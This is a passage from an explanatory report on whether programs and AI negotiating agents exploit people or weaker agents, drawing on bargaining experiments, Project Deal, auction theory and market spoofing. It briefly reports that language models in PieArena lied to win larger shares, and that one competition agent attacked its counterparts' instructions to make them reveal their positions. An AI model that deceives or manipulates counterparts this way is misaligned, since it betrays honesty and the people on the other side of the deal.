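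The losses at the slot machines were small, but they are exploitation in the strict sense, because random guessing would have avoided them and the opponents profited by modeling the individual. The average of −1.28 includes gains against the opponent that didn't learn, so the deeper opponents must have won by more, but the sample is too small to be confident about how the effect differed between opponents.

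Suspecting that their opponent had a mind seems to have protected people. *The Social Bayesian Brain* does not test how they would have played if they had known that a program was modelling them, since neither framing suggested this. People can adjust to a changing opponent. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* reports that most participants did so when their opponents' sophistication varied, although some were much better at it than others.

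### Extortion by a fixed program

A program can also exploit people without modelling them. Press and Dyson's extortion strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma works as long as its counterpart learns that cooperating pays. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested it on 60 biology students, who each played 60 rounds against one of four programs without knowing what the opponent was. Each point in the game's usual payoffs was worth 10 cents, so mutual cooperation paid each side 30 cents and mutual defection 10, according to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data.

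Two of the programs were extortioners. Relative to mutual defection, the strong one gained three times as much as the student, and the mild one one and a half times as much. The other two were generous. Whenever earnings fell short of those from mutual cooperation, the program bore more of the shortfall than the student did. With each of the four programs, a student would have earned the most by always cooperating.

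| Program | Program's average per round | Student's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 19.2 cents | about 13 cents |
| Mild extortion | 20.8 cents | about 17 cents |
| Mild generosity | 23.5 cents | about 26 cents |
| Strong generosity | 23.7 cents | about 28 cents |

The students' averages are estimates based on the relation each program enforces and the total payments. The extortioners earned more than the students they played, as the mathematics guarantees, but less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in only 34% of rounds with extortioners, compared with 68% with generous programs.

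The paper's data show that people resisted the extortioners from the beginning, although its title suggests that they gave in at first and punished the extortioner later. Cooperation with the extortioners was 30% in the first ten rounds and 40% in the last ten, a difference that was not significant. With the generous programs, it rose from 53% to 76%. By the last ten rounds, a third of the students who faced an extortioner refused to cooperate at all.

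Refusing to cooperate cost both sides money. A student who always cooperated with the strong extortioner could expect to earn about 19 cents a round, while the extortioner would earn 37. By refusing, the students gave up about 6 of their 19 cents and cost the extortioner about 18. Hilbe and colleagues estimate that each ten-point drop in cooperation cost the student 1.1 cents a round and the strong extortioner 2.9, and they interpret the refusals as costly punishment for unfairness.

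The students may have been roughly copying the program's last move, though, rather than trying to punish anyone. They cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. A person who plays this way will rarely cooperate with an extortioner, even without noticing the extortion.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test with 256 students and the two strong programs, varying the number of rounds (60 or 500) and whether students knew that their opponent was a computer. When students did not know, the generous program still earned more than the extortionate one, and its lead was even larger over 500 rounds. When they knew, the two programs did equally well over 60 rounds, but over 500 the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26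 (mutual cooperation is worth 3). Students' cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred.

Telling people that they faced a machine helped the extortioner in this experiment, although such disclosure is often proposed as a protection. It probably removed the reason to punish, since punishment can't change how a fixed program behaves. The students who gave in were making the best of their situation, because their own payoff rose along with the extortioner's. They still earned only about 1.65 points a round, compared with about 2.75 for those who faced the generous program. A company, however, can revise its program if enough customers refuse its terms, so customers who give in because "it's only a machine" may be giving up bargaining power.

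### Chess with a piece missing

Some chess programs now beat grandmasters even when they start without one of their pieces. A player missing a knight or a rook should lose against perfect play, so the program can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players, lost 14–2 in fast games against a version of the program Leela that started without a knight. Nakamura also lost 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. According to a post quoted in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Damas Clásicas, 2025), other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games in which the program started without a knight.

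More time to think seems to help the human player. Nakamura had three minutes a game plus two seconds a move. An anonymous grandmaster who had twenty minutes a game plus five seconds a move lost by only 5.5–4.5, according to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*.

A program that starts a piece down has reason to prefer a complicated position, where a person is likely to make mistakes, to a simple one that is objectively no worse but loses slowly. It is unclear from the match scores how much of Leela's success comes from such choices. Leela also plays far better chess than any person, and that alone may be enough to explain its success, as it is for Obscuro in Fog of War chess. Matches between the same grandmasters and a standard engine with the same handicap would help separate the two explanations.

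### Language models that bargain

Experiments with language models raise the same question in settings closer to everyday negotiation. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Google DeepMind, compared 216 people with two language models and with purpose-built Bayesian agents. People traded only with people, and each kind of agent traded only with its own kind, so no person played against a machine.

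In the game, three players traded coloured chips over nine turns. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had private values for the other colours. The Bayesian agents estimated the other players' values from the trades they accepted or refused, then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves. Groups of Bayesian agents achieved the largest total gains, with 74% of the maximum in the simplest version of the game. Groups of GPT-4o agents did about as well as groups of people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Both models are now several generations old.

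A group's total gain doesn't show whether members exploited each other, because whatever one member takes from another cancels out. The trading styles are more informative. People usually proposed swapping similar numbers of chips. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and their counterparts often refused. These agents might have done worse against people, because they assumed that a counterpart would accept any profitable trade, but people often reject profitable deals that seem unfair. The language models sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, so a shrewd counterpart could probably have exploited them.

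By contrast, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 52 people in Osaka bargain with GPT-5.4 and 26 bargain with one another. In each of ten rounds, two players divided 100 points. The first mover made an offer, which the second mover could accept or answer with a counteroffer. If the first mover refused the counteroffer, they made a final offer. Each delay reduced the first mover's share to 60% of its previous value and the second mover's to 40%.

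If both players cared only about points, the second mover would accept an opening offer of 16. In the final stage, the first mover could claim all 100 points, which would be worth 36 after two delays. The second mover would therefore have to offer 60 in the second stage, which would also be worth 36 to the first mover after one delay. That would leave the second mover 40, worth 16 after the same delay.

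GPT-5.4 was much less aggressive, offering 40 in 253 of its 260 openings. It also had no memory of earlier rounds, so it could not learn what a particular person would accept. For half of the people who faced it, the AI's earnings had a chance of going to another participant.

| Average for people | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4, with a possible human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
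| Opening offer they made | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Points earned moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Points earned moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| Average of the two roles | 44.7 | 46.5 | 47.9 |
| Share who accepted an opening offer below 50 | 85% | 86% | 98% |

On average, people earned slightly more against GPT-5.4 than against each other, partly because fewer rounds ended without a deal. When they moved first, they offered the AI less than they offered other people and kept more for themselves. In the treatment without a beneficiary, GPT-5.4 refused 20 opening offers and each time proposed a division that left it with less than it had just refused.

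A more calculating agent could have exploited people's willingness to accept low offers. People almost never refused a low offer when another person might benefit from the AI's earnings, and real bargaining agents usually do represent someone. In the last five rounds, people were also more willing to accept low offers from the AI than from other people. GPT-5.4 kept offering 40 and never tested how much less they would have accepted. A 2026 study by Chen and Huang, which Fu and colleagues summarise, had a different result. People played retailers who negotiated with AI suppliers, and the suppliers won higher wholesale prices when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

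### Reading the person or bargaining well

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of a language model outbargaining trained people. Business students at an elite American university negotiated by text with GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. In one exercise, the students played the seller of a property and GPT-5 played the buyer. GPT-5 captured 60.3% of the surplus across the 68 sessions in the main analysis.

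To test whether modelling the counterpart mattered, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 scaffolding in half of these sessions that made it track what the student seemed to want and plan its tactics before each message. GPT-5 won a significantly larger share than the students both with and without the scaffolding, and the two versions did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore detected little benefit from explicit modelling, although GPT-5 may already have been doing some of it without the scaffolding.

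It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the model. GPT-5 was always the buyer, and no students bought from other students in the same exercise. If the case favours buyers, a good human buyer might also have captured 60%.

Zhu and colleagues assigned the roles at random in a second exercise, a negotiation over several terms of a job offer. GPT-5, which always had the scaffolding this time, got 46.2% of the surplus and the students got 53.8%, a difference that was not significant. The students had just been coached on this type of negotiation, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the roles. It does show that GPT-5's advantage over trained people did not hold in every negotiation.

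Other results suggest that GPT-5 is simply a capable negotiator. When two copies of it negotiated a similar job offer with each other, they achieved 96% of the largest possible joint gain, compared with 87% for 23 pairs of students. A high joint gain requires skill at finding terms that suit both sides and does not depend on a weak counterpart.

Lying may also give models an advantage. In PieArena's matches between different models, the side that lied more tended to take a slightly larger share, and several models lied more often when price was the only issue. The link between lying and share is only a correlation in matches between models, and it doesn't establish that GPT-5 got its better prices from students by lying.

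None of these bargaining studies varied people's habits to see whether the machine's behaviour changed, so their results cannot distinguish exploitation from good bargaining.

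## Negotiations between stronger and weaker AI agents

Researchers can rerun a negotiation between AI agents with a different model on one side and everything else unchanged, which is nearly impossible with human negotiators. Several experiments of this kind have measured how much people lose when a weaker agent represents them. It is harder to establish whether the stronger agent wins by modelling the weaker one, because a good negotiator can do well without noticing its counterpart's habits.

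### Four copies of one market

For Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then haggled in a chat channel over real belongings, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, and nobody could intervene once trading had begun.

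The market ran four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only the deals from one all-Opus run were carried out. Agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people met to exchange the goods. Participants did not know which run would count or how the runs differed until they had completed a survey.

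Users were randomly assigned Opus or Haiku, so differences in their results can't be explained simply by Opus users owning better things. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher (not significant) |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
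| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |

The average price was $20.05, so having the stronger model was worth 12% to 13% of the average price to a buyer or seller, or about $13 over five deals. A simpler comparison, of the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, put the seller's advantage at $3.64. However, the agents chose their own trading partners, so Opus may have gained partly by finding better opportunities rather than by haggling better over the same ones.

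Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The two averages cover different goods, so the 30% gap is consistent with exploitation but doesn't establish it. When Anthropic compared sales of the same item, the buyer's model accounted for $2.45 of the $5.55 gap. The rest could reflect what the Haiku agents bought, or extra profit that Opus made specifically from weak counterparts. The $2.45 estimate can't distinguish between these explanations because it is based on the assumption that the buyer's model changes the price by the same amount whichever model is selling.

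In one published example, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, several buyers competed for it, and it sold for $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The higher asking price and the competing buyers are enough to explain Opus's better result, so it needed no insight into any particular buyer. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the selling agent and $38 with Haiku, though the seller and buyer were the same both times. That difference is harder to explain by competition.

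### Why the losers may not notice

People rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied, but the difference was not significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce.

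These results are weaker evidence of blindness than they seem. If one end of the fairness scale stood for the seller and the other for the buyer, an agent that won in both roles would still average about 4, because its ratings as a seller and as a buyer would offset each other. The sample also included only 28 people. If 61% of all users preferred their Opus results, as in this sample, researchers would need about 170 people to detect the preference reliably.

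On the other hand, the survey made noticing easier than it would be in a real market, because participants saw the results of all four runs side by side. A customer with one agent sees one price for a used bicycle and has nothing to compare it with.

### Whether instructions can make up the difference

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to negotiate hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their coworkers. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, almost entirely because their asking prices were about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices, and aggressive buyers paid no less than others. But people chose their own instructions, whereas models were assigned at random, so this comparison is less convincing than the one between models.

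In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books so that the researchers could score the results. The researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

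*未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story, reports that agents told to be tough did slightly better for their users. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books lower on their lists so that every participant would get one. This counts as weak bargaining if only each user's own result is scored, but an employee who doesn't want to look like a haggler at work might approve.

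Project Swap also showed that however strong an agent's model is, the agent can gain little for its user if it misjudges what the user wants. After the short conversation, an agent's ranking of the ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, and much less because of how they traded.

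### Haggling over cars, houses and electronics

Shops and their customers usually start from a listed price, which changes how much each side can lose. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real products, including vehicles, homes and electronic devices. Both agents knew the retail price. The seller also knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget that ranged from 20% below that cost to 20% above the retail price. Every model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

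Zhu and colleagues estimated the cost of a weak agent by comparing 39 negotiations that all the pairings below had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. These models are now old, but the differences between them are instructive.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Change in the amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
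| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Weak buyers seem to lose much less than weak sellers, but they also had less to lose, because two strong agents settled only about 6% below the retail price. A buyer that paid the full price would have overpaid by about 6.5%. As a buyer, GPT-3.5 gave up half of the available discount. In Project Deal, where used goods had no official price, the weaker model did about equally badly as buyer and seller.

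The discounts in the table understate sellers' losses, because any fall in price comes entirely out of profit. Suppose a shop pays $75 for an item that retails at $100. With the average discounts above, a DeepSeek-R1 seller would get $93.89 from a DeepSeek-R1 buyer and make $18.89. A GPT-3.5 seller would get $82.65 and make $7.65, about 60% less.

Better sellers both held out for good prices and closed many deals. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but closed too few deals, while GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models closed many deals with thin margins. GPT-4.1 balanced the two and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. When Zhu and colleagues tested six versions of Qwen2.5, the larger ones generally got better prices both as buyers and as sellers.

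### Losses that do not need a clever opponent

Every model negotiated with every other, so the results also give some indication of where the advantage comes from. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the average discounts of the best and worst buyers differed by only 2.6 percentage points. That difference should have been far larger if strong buyers profited by working out a weak seller's habits. But when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the discount varied by 14.9 points depending on who was selling.

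A second comparison also gives no sign that the strong buyer had a special advantage over a weak seller. When DeepSeek-R1 was selling, a DeepSeek-R1 buyer got a discount 3.1 points larger than a GPT-3.5 buyer did. If strong buyers exploited weak sellers, that gap should have been wider when GPT-3.5 was selling, but no two buyers differed by more than 2.6 points. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of negotiations.

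Many of the losses came from failures to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget as a buyer in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 1.7% and 0.5%. A few lines of code that reject any deal beyond the user's limit would prevent these losses against any counterpart.

Other mistakes gave the counterpart information it could use. Some sellers asked early on how much the buyer could spend. Many buyers answered, although they had been told not to reveal their budget unless necessary, and the sellers then based their offers on that number. Some buyers paid more than the retail price without objecting. The conversations alone can't show whether a seller was exploiting a habit by asking for the budget in expectation of a careless answer, because a seller with no model of the buyer could produce the same conversation by asking every customer that question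 and using whatever it heard.

Buyers with large budgets also tended to accept a price as soon as it fell below their budget. Average discounts differed by nearly 9 points between the highest and lowest budgets, partly because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only afford a discounted deal. A seller that knew this habit and the buyer's budget could ask for just under the budget every time.

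A weak counterpart is not always profitable, though. Some weak buyers kept demanding a lower price after the seller had stated its final one, until the negotiation ran out of rounds without a deal. Qwen2.5-7B did this most, especially when its budget was low. The user of either agent might also have had to pay for the wasted computation.

Repeat customers have more time to discover such habits than a counterpart in a single sale. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop. Claude lost money over time, and employees goaded it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. For the second phase, the partners used newer models and also revised the shopkeeper's instructions, so any improvement could not be credited to the models alone.

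### One model with many sets of instructions

A competition run from MIT kept the model fixed and varied the instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with every other agent over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. The paper analyses about 120,000 negotiations, while the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports a total of more than 180,000.

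Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions for warmth (such as friendliness and empathy) and dominance (such as assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). Warm agents reached deals more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on different issues, warm agents also earned more points overall. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more.

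A warm agent can therefore earn more on average even though it gets less from each deal. For example, if a trade has a surplus of $40, an agent that wins 45% of it and reaches agreement in nine of ten negotiations averages $16.20 per negotiation. One that wins 55% but reaches agreement in only seven of ten averages $15.40. Dominant agents got better terms partly at the expense of the joint gain, and they were not reliably more likely to reach agreement. Comparing only completed deals would make hard bargaining look better than it is, because it leaves out the negotiations that failed.

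The most successful agent overall prepared for negotiations by reasoning in writing, as instructed, about its role, the value of each item, acceptable prices, the counterpart's likely priorities and information, and the available strategies. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for the joint value it created and the 93rd for the value it kept. Its counterparts also rated the experience highly. The agent that kept the most value attacked its counterparts' instructions to make them reveal their positions, and it ranked in the bottom 4% for how counterparts rated the experience.

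Thinking about the counterpart was only one of the winner's five preparation steps. An agent that knew its own limits and priorities would probably bargain better even if it skipped that step. Measuring how much the step contributed would require running the same agent without it.

The competition shows that instructions can matter a great deal, which seems to conflict with Project Deal and Project Swap. But the competitors had a test environment for their agents and five days to refine their final instructions, while Project Deal's participants had a short interview. Anthropic also notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies affected their agents' performance. How much the model matters relative to the instructions depends on how different the models are and how skillfully the instructions were written.

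Differences in agents' capability and in people's skill at writing instructions could both widen existing inequalities. According to 凤凰网, Michelle Vaccaro thinks capable agents could give expert bargaining to people who have no time to learn it and cannot afford a professional, but could also reinforce existing advantages if the best-resourced people are the main users of the strongest agents. Expertise in writing instructions may be just as unevenly spread. The person who wrote the instructions that kept the most value in the competition worked for a company that specialises in AI negotiation.

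### A test that separates modelling from skill

A negotiator can get a better price through fixed skill, meaning a way of bargaining that works well against most counterparts, or by modeling the particular counterpart. Suppose two buyers would each pay up to $92 for a bicycle that its owner would sell for $60. One haggles, offering $60 and then always meeting the seller halfway. The other accepts the first price if it is $92 or less and otherwise leaves.

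| Seller's first price | Gain from the haggler | Gain from the non-haggler | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 to both | $5 | $10 | $7.50 |
| $92 to both | $16 | $32 | $24 |
| $124 to both | $32 | $0 | $16 |
| $124 to the haggler, $92 to the non-haggler | $32 | $32 | $32 |

A seller who asks everyone for $92 gains more than three times as much as one who asks everyone for $70, without modelling any buyer. No other fixed price does better on average. A seller who models buyers and adapts the price to them gains another $8. A study that compared the $70 seller with only one of the other two would show a large advantage either way, but it would not show whether the advantage came from modelling or from a better fixed price.

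To measure what modelling adds, let s_A be the way an agent bargains with counterpart A, let s_B be the way it bargains with counterpart B, and let u(s, c) be what strategy s earns against counterpart c. The benefit of matching each strategy to the right counterpart is

[u(s_A, A) − u(s_B, A)] + [u(s_B, B) − u(s_A, B)]

This difference is (32 − 16) + (32 − 0) = $48 over the two sales for the seller who adapts, and zero for a seller with one fixed price, however good that price is. Dezfouli and colleagues made a similar comparison by swapping their two adversaries in simulation, and most of the advantage disappeared.

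A seller's opening price is better evidence of whether it is modelling the buyer than its later price changes, because it comes before the buyer has done anything. A seller who takes $5 off after every refusal will end up at different prices with different buyers, although it follows one rule. Researchers could show the seller a record of one buyer's past purchases and see whether its opening price depends on whose record it saw. They could also show it the wrong buyer's record. The adapting seller would then ask the haggler for $92 and the non-haggler for $124, and earn an average of $8 per buyer, a third of what it could earn by ignoring the record and asking both for $92, while the fixed-price seller would be unaffected.

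The same design can test whether a seller models the buyer's depth of reasoning. A shallow buyer might take a high opening price as a sign that the owner values the bicycle highly, and raise its offer. A buyer that reasons one step further would expect sellers to inflate their opening prices and ignore them. A seller that can tell the two apart should inflate its price only for the shallow buyer. If it inflates the price equally for both, it may have a good general tactic, but it isn't responding to the buyer's depth.

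Even a fixed strategy can exploit people if most of them share a weakness. If more than two-thirds of buyers were hagglers, the best single price would be $124, and a seller could find it by trial and error without recognising a haggler. To detect this kind of exploitation, researchers would have to change the whole population of buyers and see whether the seller's advantage shrank.

### How the experiments measure up

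None of the negotiation experiments between AI agents has yet run this test in full, but some come closer than others.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What it can reveal about modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | The model on each side, at random | Little, because the counterparts' habits did not vary separately from their models |
| Project Swap | Models and instructions, with the same people and books | More, if the same agent's behaviour is compared across different counterparts |
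| *The Automated but Risky Game* | The model on each side, in every pairing | Whether strong buyers gain more from weak sellers |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | The instructions on each side, in every pairing | Little so far, because the analysis relates results to each agent's own warmth and dominance |

Pairing every agent with every other is a useful start, but it cannot replace experiments that change a counterpart's habits. If Opus earned more from Haiku than from another Opus on the same goods, it might have recognised Haiku's weaknesses, or Haiku might have responded badly to tactics that Opus uses on everyone.

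Existing records from the MIT competition would allow a better test, because each agent met many counterparts that had different instructions but ran on the same model. Researchers could check whether the agent that prepared in advance bargained differently with warm and dominant counterparts, and whether doing so raised its earnings. However, the agent had no record of previous meetings, so it would have had to recognise each counterpart's style within one conversation.

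More direct tests of modelling have had mixed results. In PieArena, GPT-5 got no significant benefit from tracking what the students wanted. Zhang and Sarkar's language models could often choose a suitable reply from past actions alone, but they were tested in small number games, not negotiations. Current models therefore have some ability to model a counterpart, but there is little evidence that this helps them when they bargain.

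Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives one reason why they might not. Agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but they struggle when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and behaviour. The experiments also gave them little chance to learn about individual counterparts. An agent with records of thousands of deals with the same company's negotiator would have far more to work with than any agent in Project Deal. A rule against overspending would not protect that negotiator from a counterpart that had learned exactly when it gives in.

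## Trading agents and the rules of the market

Much trade takes place under fixed rules, such as those of an auction house or a stock exchange, and the rules affect how much a trader loses by reasoning too little. In some auctions, a bidder who thinks one step ahead does as well as one who thinks ten steps ahead, but in others, thinking only one step ahead leads a bidder to overpay, even if nobody is trying to exploit that bidder.

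### Why shallow bidders overpay

When oil companies bid for the right to drill in an area, none of them knows how much oil is there, but the oil is worth about the same to whichever company wins. Economists call this a common-value auction. Each company bases its bid on its own estimate, so the one with the highest estimate usually wins, and that estimate is probably too high. Petroleum engineers noticed this problem, known as the winner's curse, in 1971.

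*Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) explains the winner's curse with the level-k model. A level-1 bidder believes that its rivals bid at random. Outbidding random bids would reveal nothing about the item, so the bidder sees no reason to bid less than its estimate. A level-2 bidder expects its rivals to bid their own estimates, so it expects to win only if all of those estimates are lower than its bid. Winning would then be a sign that it had overestimated the item's value, so it bids well below its estimate.

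Suppose seven bidders compete for an item worth $100, and each bidder's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from $88 to $112. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. On average, the highest of the seven estimates is $109 and the second-highest is $106. Crawford and Iriberri show that when N bidders have estimates spread over a range of width a, a level-1 bidder bids its estimate, an equilibrium bidder subtracts a(N − 2)/2N from its estimate, and a level-2 bidder subtracts a(N − 2)/2(N − 1).

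| All seven bidders are | Each subtracts | Average price | Winner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | $0 | $106.00 | −$6.00 |
| In equilibrium | $8.57 | $97.43 | $2.57 |
| Level 2 | $10.00 | $96.00 | $4.00 |

A bidder that reasons more deeply than its rivals gains very little from their mistakes in this auction. A level-2 bidder facing six level-1 bidders would win about once in 300 auctions and make an average profit of half a cent per auction. Its main benefit is avoiding the average loss of 86 cents it would suffer as a seventh level-1 bidder.

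The seller collects what the shallow bidders overpay, and can increase that amount by attracting more of them. The average price is $102.40 with four level-1 bidders and $109 with fifteen. Equilibrium bidders would pay less than $100 on average in both cases. The bidders' depth of reasoning also affects whether the seller should publish the item's true value. Doing so would raise the price from $97.43 to $100 with equilibrium bidders, but lower it from $106 to $100 with level-1 bidders.

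Crawford and Iriberri estimated how common each type was among inexperienced bidders in earlier experiments. In one common-value auction with 51 participants, they classified 59% as level 1 in the sense used here. That share fell to 35% when they assumed that everyone of the same type was equally prone to mistakes, but this version fitted the data less well. Under that assumption, most of the remaining participants fitted a level-1 bidder who starts from a different level 0, one who bids its own estimate. The choice of level 0 matters as much here as in the guessing game.

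The main rival explanation, cursed equilibrium, is that bidders predict one another's bids correctly but overlook what those bids reveal about the item. The level-k model fitted the data better than cursed equilibrium in two second-price experiments and slightly worse in a first-price one, where the winner pays its own bid. A more serious objection, which Crawford and Iriberri discuss, is that people in a 2005 experiment by Charness and Levin made the same error in a mathematically equivalent problem with no other players. The curse may therefore come from difficulty in reasoning about what an event would reveal, in which case teaching bidders how their rivals think would not prevent it.

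Depth of reasoning beyond level 1 makes no difference in a second-price auction if each bidder knows what the item is worth to it. Bidding that amount is the best strategy whatever the rivals do, and bidders at every level above 0 do so.

### False orders on a stock exchange

Traders on an exchange also try to infer value from what others do. The exchange publishes an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Many buy orders suggest that the price may rise. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone accepts them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. It has been illegal in the United States since 2010.

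In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) simulated markets with two kinds of trader. One kind ignored the order book and set its prices from its own information about the asset. The other learned from recent orders which prices others were likely to accept. In most of the markets without spoofing, some or all traders did best by learning, and learning usually brought prices closer to the asset's true value.

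The researchers then added a manipulator who placed large false buy orders, and kept the other traders' strategies the same. The learners took the orders as evidence of demand and offered higher prices.

| Average change caused by spoofing | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Learners' total gains | −184 | −238 |
| Total gains of traders who ignore the order book | +19 | +40 |
| Largest possible total gains, for comparison | 18,389 | 43,526 |

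The learners lost about 1% of the market's potential gains in the smaller market and 0.5% in the larger one. Little of this went to the other traders, so the market as a whole was worse off. In a separate test, the manipulator bought one unit and later sold it. False orders raised its average profit by only about 4, from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller market and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger one. A manipulator who traded more units might gain more.

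Spoofing resembles a level-k game in which traders who learn from the order book assume that orders are honest, and the manipulator reasons one step further. But a trader who doesn't reason about others at all is safe, because the manipulator can mislead only those who learn from the book. Similarly, the seller in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* needs a buyer who learns from past payoffs.

The victims could protect themselves by no longer learning from the order book, but most of them would be worse off. When Wang and colleagues let the traders, now aware that spoofing was possible, choose their strategies again, fewer learned from the order book, but in most markets some still did. Markets with learners still produced larger total gains than markets without any.

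The learners did better when they kept learning but ignored the part of the order book likely to contain false orders. They lost little by doing this in honest markets, provided they still used the best current offers. When traders could choose this strategy, spoofing no longer significantly reduced their total gains, and false orders placed elsewhere in the book had less effect. These learners gave up only one source of evidence, whereas the receiver in Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game defended itself by refusing all further trade.

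An exchange can also protect traders by hiding the best few prices on each side of the order book from everyone. This made spoofing less common in most of the simulated markets, and manipulators who tried to uncover the hidden prices generally risked more than they gained. Hiding one or two prices raised traders' total gains in moderately volatile markets, but in highly volatile ones traders lost more from the missing information than from spoofing.

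Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable and did much less harm to others in simulated markets where traders could easily buy and sell.

A program may also learn to manipulate without being designed to. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, model trading algorithms that learn from experience. In their model, a sequence of individually unremarkable orders can amount to manipulation. They conclude that conditions on the Nasdaq exchange favour algorithms learning such sequences. This is a prediction from a model and not an observation of real algorithms, but it suggests that a learned strategy can exploit simpler traders.

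### Language models that see each other's values

An agent that trades for someone, as in Project Deal, needs to know its user's price limit, but the user may lose money if the other side knows it too. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) measured how such information changes the behaviour of ten language models, including several released in 2026. The study kept the markets and instructions fixed and varied only what each agent knew about the others.

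In the auction, three buyers and three sellers, all copies of the same model, each trade one unit. The buyers submit bids and the sellers submit asking prices at the same time, without seeing anyone else's. The rules pair the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices, and trading stops at the first pair whose bid is below the ask. In one condition, the agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they also knew the exact values and costs. The table shows what share of the largest possible gains five of the models achieved over 30 markets.

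| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
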